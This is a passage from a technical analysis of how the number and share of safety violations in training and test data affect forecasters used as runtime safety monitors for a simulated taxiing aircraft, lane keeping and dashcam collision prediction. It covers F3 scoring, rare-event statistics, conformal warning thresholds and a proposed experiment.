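| Total recorded time | 111 hours | 51 minutes | 111 hours |
| Violating test windows | about 49,000 | 149 | about 2,270 |
| Runs with a violation in the test portion | 1,038 | 59 | 437 |
| Share of runs | 52% | 33.7% | 21.9% |
| Share of test windows (estimated) | 52% | 25–34% | 2.4% |

Dataset size did not decide the scores, or heading would have matched distance. The number of violations did not decide them either. Lane keeping had the fewest, with a fifteenth as many violating windows as heading, but it scored better than heading for all four forecasters at all four published quantiles from the median up. Its forecasters did this while seeing only three seconds of the past, although a lookback that short had badly hurt the heading forecasts.

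This result is also unlikely to be luck with a small test set. If we treat the 59 violating episodes as the real sample size, the transformer's recall at the 0.975 quantile could plausibly be as low as 0.89 instead of 0.95, and its precision as low as 0.56 instead of 0.68. With both at those lower values, F3 would still be 0.84.

The last row of the table is an estimate because the article does not give the total number of test windows. For the taxi, the calculations below use a total of about 94,000, which assumes that all 1,996 runs had 47 test windows each. The 1,038 runs with violations averaged 47 violating windows each, or 49,000 in all. The average run lasted 200 seconds, so the last fifth of every run would together come to about 80,000 seconds and about 80,000 windows, but a 40-second test portion cannot hold 47 windows. Either the runs with violations were longer than average or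 there were more windows than the average duration implies. Using 80,000 instead would change no score by more than about 0.03. Readers can count the windows using the recordings in the researchers' public replication package. For lane keeping, 175 test portions of about 3.5 seconds suggest a total of 450 to 600 windows.

Both measures of the violation rate put the three datasets in the same order as the scores, but this is weak evidence. Three scores can fall in six orders, so a property unrelated to accuracy has a one in six chance of matching them. If four unrelated properties are tried, the chance that at least one will match is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%.

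The advice concerns training data, but the published violation rates describe the test portions, and the two could differ a lot, especially for heading. Some runs began with the nose up to 10 degrees off, and the resulting violations fall in the first seconds of a run, which all went into training. If starting headings were spread evenly from −10 to 10 degrees, half of the 1,996 runs would have begun in violation. The heading forecasters would then have trained on about 1,000 violations from the starts of runs alone, more than twice the number of runs with a heading violation in the test portion.

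### What the violation rate does to a score

Suppose that a share v of all windows contain a violation. The monitor warns in a share R of those windows (its recall) and in a share f of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of N windows, it gives R × v × N correct warnings and f × (1 − v) × N false ones. The precision is therefore

P = Rv / (Rv + f(1 − v))

Only R and f describe the forecaster. The violation rate v belongs to the test set, and precision depends on it heavily. Substituting the same quantities into the count formula for F3 gives

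F3 = 10Rv / (10Rv + 9(1 − R)v + f(1 − v))

At the 0.975 quantile, the transformer's heading forecasts had a recall of 0.857 and 2,386 false alarms in about 91,700 safe windows, so the false-alarm rate f was about 2.6%. At the 0.995 quantile, recall was 0.932 and f was about 5.2%. In the next table, each pair of recall and f stays fixed, and only the violation rate of the test set changes.

| Share of test windows with a violation | Precision, q = 0.975 | F3, q = 0.975 | Precision, q = 0.995 | F3, q = 0.995 |
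|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 2.4% (heading) | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 52% (distance) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Precision at the 0.995 quantile triples between the second row and the last, although the model is the same. As violations become more common, misses replace false alarms as the main cause of lower F3 scores, so the better choice of quantile changes from the lower of the two to the higher, more cautious one.

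Raw scores can mislead when datasets have different violation rates, as the comparison with lane keeping shows. At the 0.995 quantile, the transformer's precision was 0.605 for lane keeping and 0.308 for heading, even though the lane-keeping monitor raised false alarms far more often. It raised 97 in only 300 to 450 safe windows, a rate of between a fifth and a third, while the heading monitor raised a false alarm in one safe window out of 20. The heading monitor's precision was lower only because its test set had nearly 40 safe windows for every violating one. On a test set with the same share of violations as the lane-keeping set, it would score an F3 of 0.92 to 0.93, the same as the lane-keeping monitor's 0.927, so the difference in violation rates is enough to account for the entire gap between the two datasets.

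The gap between heading and distance is harder to divide up. The transformer's best scores were 0.785 for heading and 0.994 for distance, a gap of 0.209. One can score the heading forecaster at the distance data's violation rate, or the distance forecaster at the heading data's rate. Either way, one can keep the 0.975 quantile or again pick the best of the four published quantiles.

| Calculation | F3 in the study | F3 at the other violation rate | Share of the gap |
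|---|---|---|---|
| Heading forecaster, quantile kept | 0.785 | 0.867 | 39% |
| Heading forecaster, best quantile | 0.785 | 0.934 | 71% |
| Distance forecaster, quantile kept | 0.994 | 0.835 | 76% |
| Distance forecaster, best quantile | 0.994 | 0.957 | 18% |

In every version of the calculation, the violation rate explains only part of the gap. No single percentage is correct, because the effect of the rate depends on how many misses and false alarms a forecaster makes to begin with. The distance forecaster's median forecasts had few of either, so they would keep a high F3 even where violations are rare. The calculations assume that changing the share of violating windows doesn't make either the violating or the safe windows harder or easier to forecast.

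A monitor that warned in every window would score an F3 of about 0.92 on the distance data, about 0.8 on the lane-keeping data and 0.20 on the heading data. DeepAR scored 0.961 on distance, but it raised false alarms in at least two out of five safe windows. The transformer closed 93% of the gap between the always-warn monitor's score and a perfect score on distance, its best result. It did no better on lane keeping, where it closed 55% to 70% of the gap, than on heading, where it closed 73%.

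Sharifi and colleagues left out forecasts longer than 12 seconds because of this effect. The same objection applies to comparing a test set where half the windows contain a violation with one where one window in 40 does.

### Why recall fell as well

The violation rate cannot fully explain the difference between the distance and heading scores, because recall is calculated only from the violating windows. At the 0.975 quantile, the transformer's recall was 0.998 for distance and 0.857 for heading. This gap in recall is the best evidence for the researchers' view, since having too few heading violations to learn from would produce it. The aircraft, simulator, scenarios and lookback were the same for both, so they cannot explain the gap.

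But the heading violations were also a different kind of event. A violation lasting D seconds appears in D + 2 windows, but only three of these begin before the crossing and so test whether the monitor can forecast it.

For heading, the 437 runs contain 2,270 violating windows, an average of 5.2 per run, which is consistent with one violation of about three seconds in each run. If so, three of every 5.2 violating windows, or 58%, would begin before the crossing.

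By contrast, in nearly all the runs with distance violations, the aircraft must have been outside the limit throughout the test portion, as expected of an aircraft on TinyTaxiNet's phantom line. No taxi run lasted four minutes, so no test portion was longer than 48 seconds, yet the violating runs averaged 47 violating windows. Very few of the 49,000 windows can therefore have contained a new crossing of the limit.

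An invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one in ten of the 1,038 violating runs crossed the distance limit during its test portion. That makes about 310 windows that begin before a crossing, or 0.6% of the total. Now take a forecaster that catches three quarters of such windows, whatever the requirement, and every window in which the aircraft is already outside. Its recall would be

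- 1 − 0.25 × 0.006 = 0.998 for distance
- 1 − 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.855 for heading

These figures almost exactly match the published ones, even though the imaginary forecaster is equally skilled at both tasks. The one in ten is an assumption that fits, and the true number of crossings could be higher or lower. But the drop in recall may not mean that the heading forecasters learned less.

The usual simple baseline in forecasting would have made the problem visible. It repeats the last known value, so it predicts a violation only if the aircraft is already in one. With one crossing in every ten violating runs, this rule would get an F3 of 0.994 for distance, the same as the transformer's best. For heading, with one three-second violation per run, it would get about 0.44. The gap between the two requirements would be even larger than the transformer's, even though the rule learns nothing from violations.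 The paper did include DeepAR as a baseline, but DeepAR is a trained neural network, so it cannot show how much of a score requires no training.

The transformer looks better on heading, where its score of 0.785 is far above 0.44, so it must have anticipated many heading violations. On this view, the heading dataset gives the clearest evidence that the method works, even though its score is the lowest.

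### The test used later parts of the training runs

The researchers split every run by time, which is common in forecasting and was also done in the studies that introduced the four models. This method suits a shop that wants to predict next month's sales of a product from the past two years' sales, because the product stays the same. It suits aircraft less well, because an aircraft in service will meet combinations of light, cloud and starting position that no recording contains.

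In the taxiing study, the forecasters had trained on about 160 seconds of every run they were tested on. If the aircraft spent most of that time on the phantom line, a forecaster could learn that this run stays there. It could recognise individual runs because the scenario is one of its inputs, and each scenario had its own starting distance and heading. The results don't show that the forecasters did this, but the test could not have detected it.

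This matters most for the advice about variety, because the main reason to collect varied violations is to prepare the forecaster for new circumstances. A test that uses only familiar scenarios cannot measure that benefit, since a forecaster that had merely memorised the varied runs might score the same as one that had learned from them.

The lane-keeping test has the same weakness, but worse. Its 175 episodes came from 31 laps of one track, and the test portions, which averaged three and a half seconds, came directly after the driving used for training.

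### Heading and distance are different things to predict

Distance from the centreline changes slowly. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres a second with its nose 5 degrees off moves sideways by 5 × sin 5°, or 0.44 metres, each second, which adds up to 1.3 metres in three seconds. An aircraft 3 metres from the line therefore cannot break the 5-metre requirement within the forecast unless its nose is further off. Heading can change by several degrees in the same time. This fits the transformer's much larger median error for heading, though that median includes safe windows as well as violating ones.

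The lane-keeping study differs in even more ways, including the vehicle, simulator, network output and lookback. The researchers also tuned each forecaster's settings separately for each dataset. With this many differences, nobody can attribute the scores to the violations alone.

The choice of forecaster had a larger effect than the choice of dataset. At the 0.995 quantile, F3 for heading ranged from 0.481 for DeepAR to 0.774 for the transformer, a difference of 0.29 with the same violations. At that quantile, the transformer's scores for heading and distance differed by 0.22.

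Moving the limit would separate the effect of the target variable from the effect of the violation count. If the limit were 4 metres instead of 5, the same recordings would contain more violations. The safety metric would rise by 1 metre at every moment, but the researchers subtract its mean before training, so the training data and the resulting forecaster would stay the same. The forecaster's scores would still change, because the new limit would change which windows count as violating. Violations are therefore not a special kind of training example for a model that forecasts the metric, though the amount of training data that covers movement near and beyond the limit could matter.

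Sharifi and colleagues also analyzed differences within a single dataset. They fitted a regression tree, which sorts scenarios into groups with similar scores, to the transformer's results for distance. The tree explained 68% of the variation in F3. The lowest score, 0.952, came on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. Clearer afternoons scored 0.973, and mornings on which the aircraft started with its nose 7.5 to 10 degrees off to one side scored 0.984.

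They suggest generating more runs in the difficult conditions and retraining, and left testing this to future work. It might help, but Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs evenly over each condition, so the dataset probably didn't lack recordings of cloudy afternoons. Those runs may be harder to forecast, or violations may be less common in them, which would lower F3 for the reason already given.

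### Nobody varied the variety

The distance and heading data come from the same 1,996 scenarios, so they cover the same range of daylight, cloud and starting positions. Their scores still differ by 0.21, so a difference in the variety of scenarios did not cause the gap.

If anything, the results suggest that less varied violations are associated with better forecasts. The phantom line accounts for many of the distance violations, and an aircraft on it behaves much the same from one run to the next. The dataset with the best scores may therefore have had the most uniform violations. A monitor trained on many similar, long-lasting violations would easily forecast them later in the same runs, but would still be unprepared for a different failure.

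The two studies didn't test whether a forecaster trained on many sorts of failure does better on a new one. It may well do better, so the advice could still be right.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The existing taxiing recordings are probably enough for a proper test. The first step is to set aside about 400 complete runs and keep every part of them out of training. Testing all the forecasters on these runs gives them the same unseen scenarios and the same violation rate, so differences in precision and F3 can come only from the forecasters.

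Size, count and rate can't all vary independently, but two sizes and two counts are enough to tell them apart, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores:

| Training runs | Runs with a violation | Violation rate (runs) | Score if only size matters | Score if only count matters | Score if only rate matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 20% | lower | lower | middle |
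| 600 | 60 | 10% | higher | lower | lowest |
| 300 | 120 | 40% | lower | higher | highest |
| 600 | 120 | 20% | higher | higher | middle |

The pattern might be a mixture, but the experiment would measure the size of each effect. Testing more sizes and counts would produce curves instead of four points. Some studies of dashcam video have varied dataset size directly.

To test variety, the experimenter builds two versions of each of the four datasets. In one, all the violations come from similar circumstances, such as cloudy afternoons on which the aircraft followed the phantom line. In the other, the same number of violations come from many times of day, starting positions and kinds of failure. The total length of the violations should also match, so that a difference in the number of violating windows isn't mistaken for an effect of variety. The safe runs are the same in both. If the model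 trained on the varied version does better on the unseen runs, and especially on failures missing from the uniform version, the gain must come from variety.

Three choices in the scoring would avoid the difficulties of the original comparison:

- **Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.** Each monitor gets a warning threshold that produces false alarms in, say, 5% of safe windows. The experimenter sets the threshold on separate tuning runs. Recall then shows how well the monitors detect violations without rewarding one for being more cautious.
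- **Separate scores for windows that begin before the crossing.** These show whether a monitor gives any early warning.
- **Untrained baselines.** One repeats the last value of the metric and another extends its recent trend in a straight line.

The experimenter should also draw each training set several times, because the original study's 30 repetitions all used the same recordings. Drawing each of the eight datasets ten times, and training three times on each draw, would take 240 training runs per forecaster.

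That would take little computing time. Sharifi and colleagues used a little over 7,500 GPU hours for their whole study. If they tried every combination of settings in their published list, tuning alone took 19,440 training runs, so each run averaged under 25 minutes. At that rate, 240 runs would take less than 100 GPU hours. Tuning the settings again for each dataset would add to this, but models would also train faster on the smaller datasets.

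Running the experiment for both distance and heading would show whether the answer depends on what the model forecasts. Additional violations might help little with a slow drift that a straight line can predict, but much more with a sudden change in heading.

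## How many violations does a forecaster need?

The number depends on what the violations are for. About 20 are enough to set a warning threshold that should miss at most 5% of violations. With 100, an estimate of the violation rate is typically off by 10%, and about 300 give a good chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up 1% of all violations. Statistics shows how fast estimates improve with more violations, but no formula gives the number that a neural network needs to learn to forecast well.

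### Why the number of events limits precision

Suppose an engineer only wants to know how often violations happen. The engineer records N independent windows, each with a small probability p of containing a violation, and expects to count n = Np violations. By chance, that count varies by about √(Np(1 − p)), which is nearly √n because p is small. The relative error is therefore about 1/√n. It is 10% with 100 violations, and halving it to 5% requires 400 violations.

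The number of safe windows barely affects the relative error, which is 9.95% if the 100 violations come from 10,000 windows and 10.0% if they come from a million.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, show that no better unbiased method could escape this limit. They use Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is

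I(p) = 1 / (p(1 − p)), or about 1/p when p is small.

The Cramér–Rao bound implies that an unbiased estimate of a small probability p from N independent observations has a variance of at least about p/N. The relative error is therefore at least about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of events. Li and colleagues put the chance of a crash in a single time step of driving between one in a billion and one in a million. If it is one in a billion, a billion time steps contain one crash on average, and the minimum relative error is about 100%. If it is one in a million, they contain 1,000 crashes on average, and the minimum is about 3%.

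Besides the average rate of violations, a forecaster must learn how the risk depends on what it observes, such as how fast the aircraft is drifting. If it compares the average drift speed before violations with the average in safe windows, the standard error of the difference is √(1/number of violations + 1/number of safe windows), in units of the standard deviation of drift speed.

| Violations | Safe windows | Error |
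|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 0.059 |

Beyond about ten safe windows per violation, more of them hardly help, because the remaining error comes from the violations.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The proof assumes that events become ever rarer as the dataset grows, but that their total number still rises and the inputs keep the same effect on the odds. Wang's example is using a phone while driving, which may raise the chance of an accident without making accidents common. Under these conditions, the error in the model's weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√(number of events), whatever the total amount of data.

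Wang checked the result on simulated data with one input, whose true weight was 1. The typical errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

| Total examples | Events | Typical error in the weight | 1/√events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a thousand times as much data, the error fell to a third of its original size, about the drop expected from eight times as many events. If precision had depended on the total amount of data, the error would have fallen to about a thirtieth.

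Wang conjectures that the conclusion holds for rare events generally, but the proof covers only logistic regression. The conclusion also requires violations to be rare, which complicates its use for the taxiing and lane-keeping forecasters. Violations occupy about 2.4% of test windows in the heading data but about half in the distance data.

The examples also have to be independent, and overlapping windows from the same run are not. The distance test data has 49,000 violating windows, which would give a relative error of 0.5% if each were a separate event. But they come from only 1,038 runs, and counting runs instead would give an error of 3%. For lane keeping, the relative error is 8% if we count the 149 windows and 13% if we count the 59 episodes.

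The third complication is that Sharifi and colleagues' forecasters predict the safety metric, so they also learn from safe windows. Such forecasters can therefore work with fewer violations than yes-or-no forecasters, but their cautious forecasts still need a lot of data because outcomes above the high quantile are scarce, whether or not they are violations. At the 0.995 quantile, collecting 100 such outcomes for a given situation would take about 20,000 comparable windows.

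### Few violations or a low share of violations

These results concern absolute rarity, which is a shortage of violations. Relative rarity, where violations are a small share of the data, can cause problems even when there are plenty of them. A classifier can reach a low training loss by favouring the common class (*From Imbalance to Evidence*, 2026).

A textbook case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a yes-or-no monitor sums up each window in a single danger score. The scores of safe and violating windows follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart, and there are η safe windows for every violating one. A monitor that makes as few errors as possible in total will miss this share of violations:

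Φ(−d/2 + ln(η)/d),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Safe windows per violating window | Violations missed, d = 3 | Violations missed, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 23% | 0.4% |
| 40 (about the ratio in the heading data) | 39% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 51% | 1.3% |

This monitor already uses the exact curves, so more data would not help it. It misses violations because it weighs misses and false alarms equally, and false alarms have far more chances to occur. If it instead counts each miss nine times, as the F3 score does, it misses 16% of violations at a ratio of 40 to 1 and d = 3, and raises false alarms in 2.3% of safe windows. The transformer's heading warnings at the 0.975 quantile had similar error rates, 14% and 2.6%, so d = 3 is realistic.

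Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, build their theory on this formula. To allow for estimation noise, they multiply the separation by the square root of the number of examples per input feature. This scaling can't hold indefinitely, because collecting more data doesn't move the two classes further apart. They also took a balanced genomic dataset and gradually made one class rarer, until the ratio reached 400 to 1. Recall on the rare class collapsed at high ratios, sooner for simple models such as logistic regression than for ensembles of decision trees. But they held the number of examples per feature fixed, so the rare class shrank in number as well as in share, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

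In *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), Japkowicz varied training set size, class imbalance and task difficulty independently across 125 artificial tasks. Each task had a single input between 0 and 1. That range was divided into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal intervals that alternated between two classes, so more intervals made the task harder. The training sets started with about 300 to 5,000 points, and Japkowicz then reduced one class to as little as a sixteenth of its original size. The test sets were always balanced, so the share of rare examples could not affect the scores as it did in the comparison of taxiing and driving data.

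A small neural network handled any degree of imbalance when there were only two intervals, but imbalance did more damage as the number of intervals rose to 16. The size of the training set made no clear difference to the gap between balanced and imbalanced tasks, so Japkowicz concluded that the share of rare examples matters separately from their number. Japkowicz also notes that having too few examples of a class is harmful in itself. The results varied a lot between repetitions, so they establish general trends but not exact sizes. Japkowicz and Stephen (2002) later studied the same questions with decision trees, support vector machines and real-world data.

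The intervals roughly correspond to kinds of violation. With 32 intervals, a model has to learn 16 separate regions for the rare class, and in the smallest and most imbalanced of those tasks each region had about one example.

*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in networks trained on 30 real datasets. Typically, the network got at least 99% of the common class right within three passes through the data, while its accuracy on the rare class fell to zero. It later learned the rare training examples, but mostly by memorising them, and did worse on new rare examples.

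The exceptions help separate the causes. In one dataset of computer attacks, the common class outnumbered the rare one by 110 to 1, yet the network learned both equally well because the classes barely overlapped. Two other datasets were similar in difficulty and had ratios of roughly 40 to 1. The network did poorly at first on the rare class in the smaller dataset, which had only seven rare examples, but not in the larger one, which contained mammography data. Having few rare examples therefore seems to do harm beyond the effect of their low share, although the two datasets may differ in other ways. The study provides little evidence of how well the network generalised from those seven examples, because holding back a fifth of the data for testing leaves only one or two rare cases to test on.

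Some examples also improve a model much less than others. In *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024), adding 3,250 easy images of handwritten digits raised accuracy on easy test images from 47% to 80%. Adding 5,000 hard images raised accuracy on hard test images only from 17% to 24%, about a seventh as much per image. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) cites work by Dudjak and colleagues that ranked noise, such as wrong labels, as the most harmful factor, followed by overlap between classes and then imbalance. Engineers who count violations should therefore also check how hard they are to recognise and how accurately the system recorded them.

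### What reweighting and oversampling can repair

Engineers often try to correct for a low share of violations without collecting more. They can reweight the training penalty so that each violation counts more, oversample by repeating violations, or undersample by dropping safe examples. All three give violations more weight in training, so they can repair the effects of relative rarity. They don't reduce absolute rarity, because they add no new violations. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* similarly warns that artificially balancing a training set may ease the symptoms but does not remove the underlying problem.

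In Japkowicz's tasks, both oversampling and undersampling greatly reduced errors on the harder problems, and undersampling did better as the training sets grew. In Mustapha and colleagues' datasets, oversampling also raised accuracy on the rare class, but this mostly came with lower accuracy on the common class, and a large gap remained between the two where imbalance was severe. They trained the oversampled networks with a different stopping rule, which may explain some of the change.

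Undersampling the safe examples can save a lot of computation with little loss of precision. Wang simulated 100,000 examples with about 400 events and kept every event. Estimates from a tenth of the safe examples were almost as good as those from all of them, but estimates from only as many safe examples as events were significantly less precise. This agrees with the table of drift speeds above, where 100 safe windows per 100 violations were too few.

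Oversampling can make estimates worse. When Wang copied each event a random number of times, some events counted more than others by chance. With an average of one extra copy per event, the variance rose by 25%, as much as it would if a fifth of the events were thrown away. Giving every event the same weight avoids this increase.

All three methods distort the predicted probabilities unless someone corrects them. Suppose an engineer trains a yes-or-no forecaster on equal numbers of safe and violating windows, then uses it where 2.4% of windows contain violations. A forecast of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. In operation, the odds are 9 × 0.024/0.976, or 0.22, so the true probability is only 18%. Wang's correction for logistic regression is to add a constant to the weighted sum.

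Quantile forecasts have the same weakness. If an engineer repeats the violating windows, the forecast 0.995 quantile will be too high for real operation, and the metric will exceed it less than one time in 200. Quantile forecasts also need reweighting less, because their training loss already penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates.

### How number limits variety

Collecting more violations also brings in more kinds of them, but rare kinds arrive slowly. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of all violations and each new violation is an independent draw. The chance that n violations include none of that kind is 0.99ⁿ. To push this below 5%, we need

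n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1,

or 299 violations. In general, it takes about three divided by the kind's share:

| Share of all violations | Violations for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If there are 20 such kinds, each making up 1% of violations, a collection of 299 violations will miss one kind on average, and about 600 are needed for a 95% chance of including all 20. A collection of 59, the number of violating episodes in the lane-keeping test data, has only a 45% chance of including any particular one of these kinds.

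A forecaster also learns little from a single example. An engineer needs to collect about 1,570 violations to have a 95% chance of getting at least ten examples of a kind that makes up 1% of all violations. Even ten examples leave a relative error of 32% in any estimate about that kind, by the rule for a simple rate.

The calculation assumes that the dataset contains violations in their natural proportions. Recording ordinary operation for longer collects them in those proportions, but a simulator can search for unusual ones directly.

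### Setting a warning threshold with about 20 violations

Setting the threshold for an existing forecaster takes far fewer violations than training one. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes how to set the threshold so that it limits the share of missed violations. The approach uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case against past ones.

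For the taxiing aircraft, the procedure might go like this:

1. Set aside 19 violations that the forecaster has not trained on.
2. For each one, record the highest value of the safety metric that the forecaster predicted beforehand.
3. Find the lowest of the 19 values, say −0.4 metres. This is the violation that looked least dangerous in advance.
4. From then on, warn whenever the forecast reaches −0.4 metres or more, instead of waiting for zero.

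If a new violation is approaching and it resembles the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it looks less dangerous than all the others. The chance of that is 1 in 20, or 5%, however poor the forecaster is.

Nineteen violations is the borderline for a 5% miss rate. Luo and colleagues' rule aims for strictly less than 5%, so it needs at least 20 violations and warns every time if it has fewer. They recommend about 30 in practice. They contrast this with a standard statistical method that needs at least ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) violations to verify a miss rate of ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, that is about 600. In the most favourable case, 59 independent violations are enough to verify the same miss rate with the same confidence. This requires a fixed monitor to catch all 59, which a monitor that missed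 5% of violations would do less than 5% of the time.

The tests used recordings of real driving. An existing model predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the monitor had to warn if one would come too close. The warning threshold was based on 50 to 70 dangerous cases in one dataset and about 50 in another, and the miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the target in both. The false alarm rate was well below 1% in the first dataset.

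The guarantee covers only misses, and false alarms depend on how well the forecaster separates dangerous situations from safe ones. In a second test, the monitor had to predict when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms in 11% of successful attempts. When random numbers replaced its danger score, misses stayed within the limit, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95%.

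Having too few violations also leads to false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that with T violations, any ranking rule of this type that keeps the miss rate below ε must raise false alarms in at least a fraction 1 − (1 + T)ε of safe cases. With nine violations and a 5% limit on misses, that is at least half of safe cases.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of violations that an engineer could have collected. With 19 independent violations, the threshold has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of missing more than 5% of future violations and a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of missing more than 10%. An engineer who wants confidence in a particular monitor needs a larger set.

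The guarantee also requires the old and new violations to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Overlapping windows from one run don't meet this condition, so Luo and colleagues took only one vehicle's path from each driving scene. A change of airport, season or steering network could also break the condition.

Even when the limit holds, it applies only to violations as a whole. A monitor could miss every violation of a kind that makes up 1% of the total and still keep its overall misses below 5%. A set of 19 violations has only a 17% chance of including one of that kind. The researchers suggest separate guarantees for particular conditions, such as rain, as future work. Each guarantee would need its own set of violations.

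The method doesn't depend on the share of violations in the data, because it sets the threshold from the dangerous cases alone. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to raise that share, the results hardly changed. An engineer can therefore use a simulator to produce a high proportion of violations without breaking the guarantee, as long as they resemble those in real operation.

### How long it takes to wait for violations

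Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity also makes training less efficient. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections computed from its training examples. If only one example in a million is safety-critical, the others add only random noise to that average. Under a simplifying assumption, they show that training on the safety-critical examples alone would then reduce the variance of the correction by a factor of at least a million. They count successful escapes from danger as safety-critical, as well as crashes.

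The argument applies best to a model that learns only from whether a crash happened. The argument assumes that a model learns nothing on average from ordinary examples, but a model that forecasts the safety metric does learn from them.

Their paper also notes that test vehicles had about two disengagements per 100,000 miles in California's 2021 reports. In a disengagement, the automated system stops driving and a human takes over, which is not always a safety violation. At one event every 50,000 miles, waiting for 150 events would take 7.5 million miles of driving, or more than 28 years for a single car averaging 30 miles an hour day and night.

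| Purpose | Events | Miles at the 2021 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold that misses 5% on average | 19 | 950,000 |
| Confirm that a monitor misses under 5%, if it misses none | 59 | 3 million |
| Estimate a rate with a typical error of 10% | 100 | 5 million |
| Estimate a rate with a typical error of 8% | 150 | 7.5 million |
| Probably include one example of a 1% kind | 299 | 15 million |
| Probably include ten examples of a 1% kind | 1,570 | 79 million |

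These historical distances do not describe the vehicles of 2026. More serious events are far rarer. Li and colleagues give a rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2023, mostly by humans. At that rate, 150 deaths would occur over about 12 billion miles.

Waiting for violations to occur also takes longer as a system improves. If an update makes violations ten times rarer, collecting the same number takes ten times as many miles. The old recordings may no longer help, because the updated system may fail in different ways.

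Violations were much more frequent in the taxiing simulator. The test portions alone contained 437 runs with a heading violation in 111 hours of simulated taxiing, or about one every 15 minutes. But TinyTaxiNet was a weak network. If a network failed a tenth as often, the same sampling method would need about 1,110 hours to find as many violations.

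## What do other driving studies show about the number and share of violations?

More data usually improved the forecasts, though often only modestly, and the share of violations mattered little when the training method accounted for it. When the dashcam company Nexar trained the same collision forecaster on about 27 times as many videos, half of them dangerous in both cases, the forecaster's main accuracy score rose from 0.86 to 0.91. In a simulated driving task, warning rules did about as well when 5% of the training runs were unsafe as when 15% were. There is also some evidence that variety matters. A forecaster trained only on incidents with cars and trucks missed more of the incidents that involved pedestrians, cyclists and animals. But no study changed only the number of violations.

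### The Nexar videos and how they are scored

Nexar sells driving data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that more data improves forecasters. Its staff assembled the videos, built the forecasters and ran most of the tests described below.

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes the 1,500 dashcam videos that Nexar has made public. The cameras started recording when a motion sensor detected hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these recordings, and the researchers selected 400 collisions, 350 near misses and 750 videos with neither. The safe half is not a sample of ordinary driving, because those drivers also braked or accelerated sharply. Nearly half of the dangerous videos are near misses, which involve no collision, so there are fewer violations than dangerous videos.

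The forecasters trained on these videos output a single probability that the car carrying the camera is about to collide or need an emergency manoeuvre. On average, the event happens 1.6 seconds after an attentive person could first recognise the danger.

The usual score is average precision, which measures how well a forecaster ranks dangerous clips above safe ones. Suppose a test has three dangerous and three safe clips, and the forecaster's probabilities put them in this order, from most to least dangerous:

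dangerous, dangerous, safe, dangerous, safe, safe

Going down the list, we compute the precision at each dangerous clip, counting every clip so far as a warning. That gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Average precision is the mean of the three, 0.92. In general, it is

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall when the warning threshold is at the nth level. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of dangerous clips in the test set, so average precision depends on that share, as other scores based on precision do.

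A second score, AUC, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous clip gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing scores 0.5 on any test set.

### About 27 times as much data at the same share

*BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) compared two forecasters with the same architecture and training procedure. BADAS-Open was trained on the 1,500 public videos, and BADAS-1.0 on 40,000 of the company's private videos, of which 20,000 showed collisions or near misses. Both started from V-JEPA2, a Meta video model trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled video.

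The researchers tested the forecasters on Nexar's test clips and on three public collections of accident videos. In the public collections, 40% to 92% of the accidents did not involve the car with the camera, so the researchers removed those accidents.

| Test set | Dangerous clips | Safe clips | AP, BADAS-Open | AP, BADAS-1.0 | AUC, BADAS-Open | AUC, BADAS-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 672 | 672 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
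| DAD | 13 | 301 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
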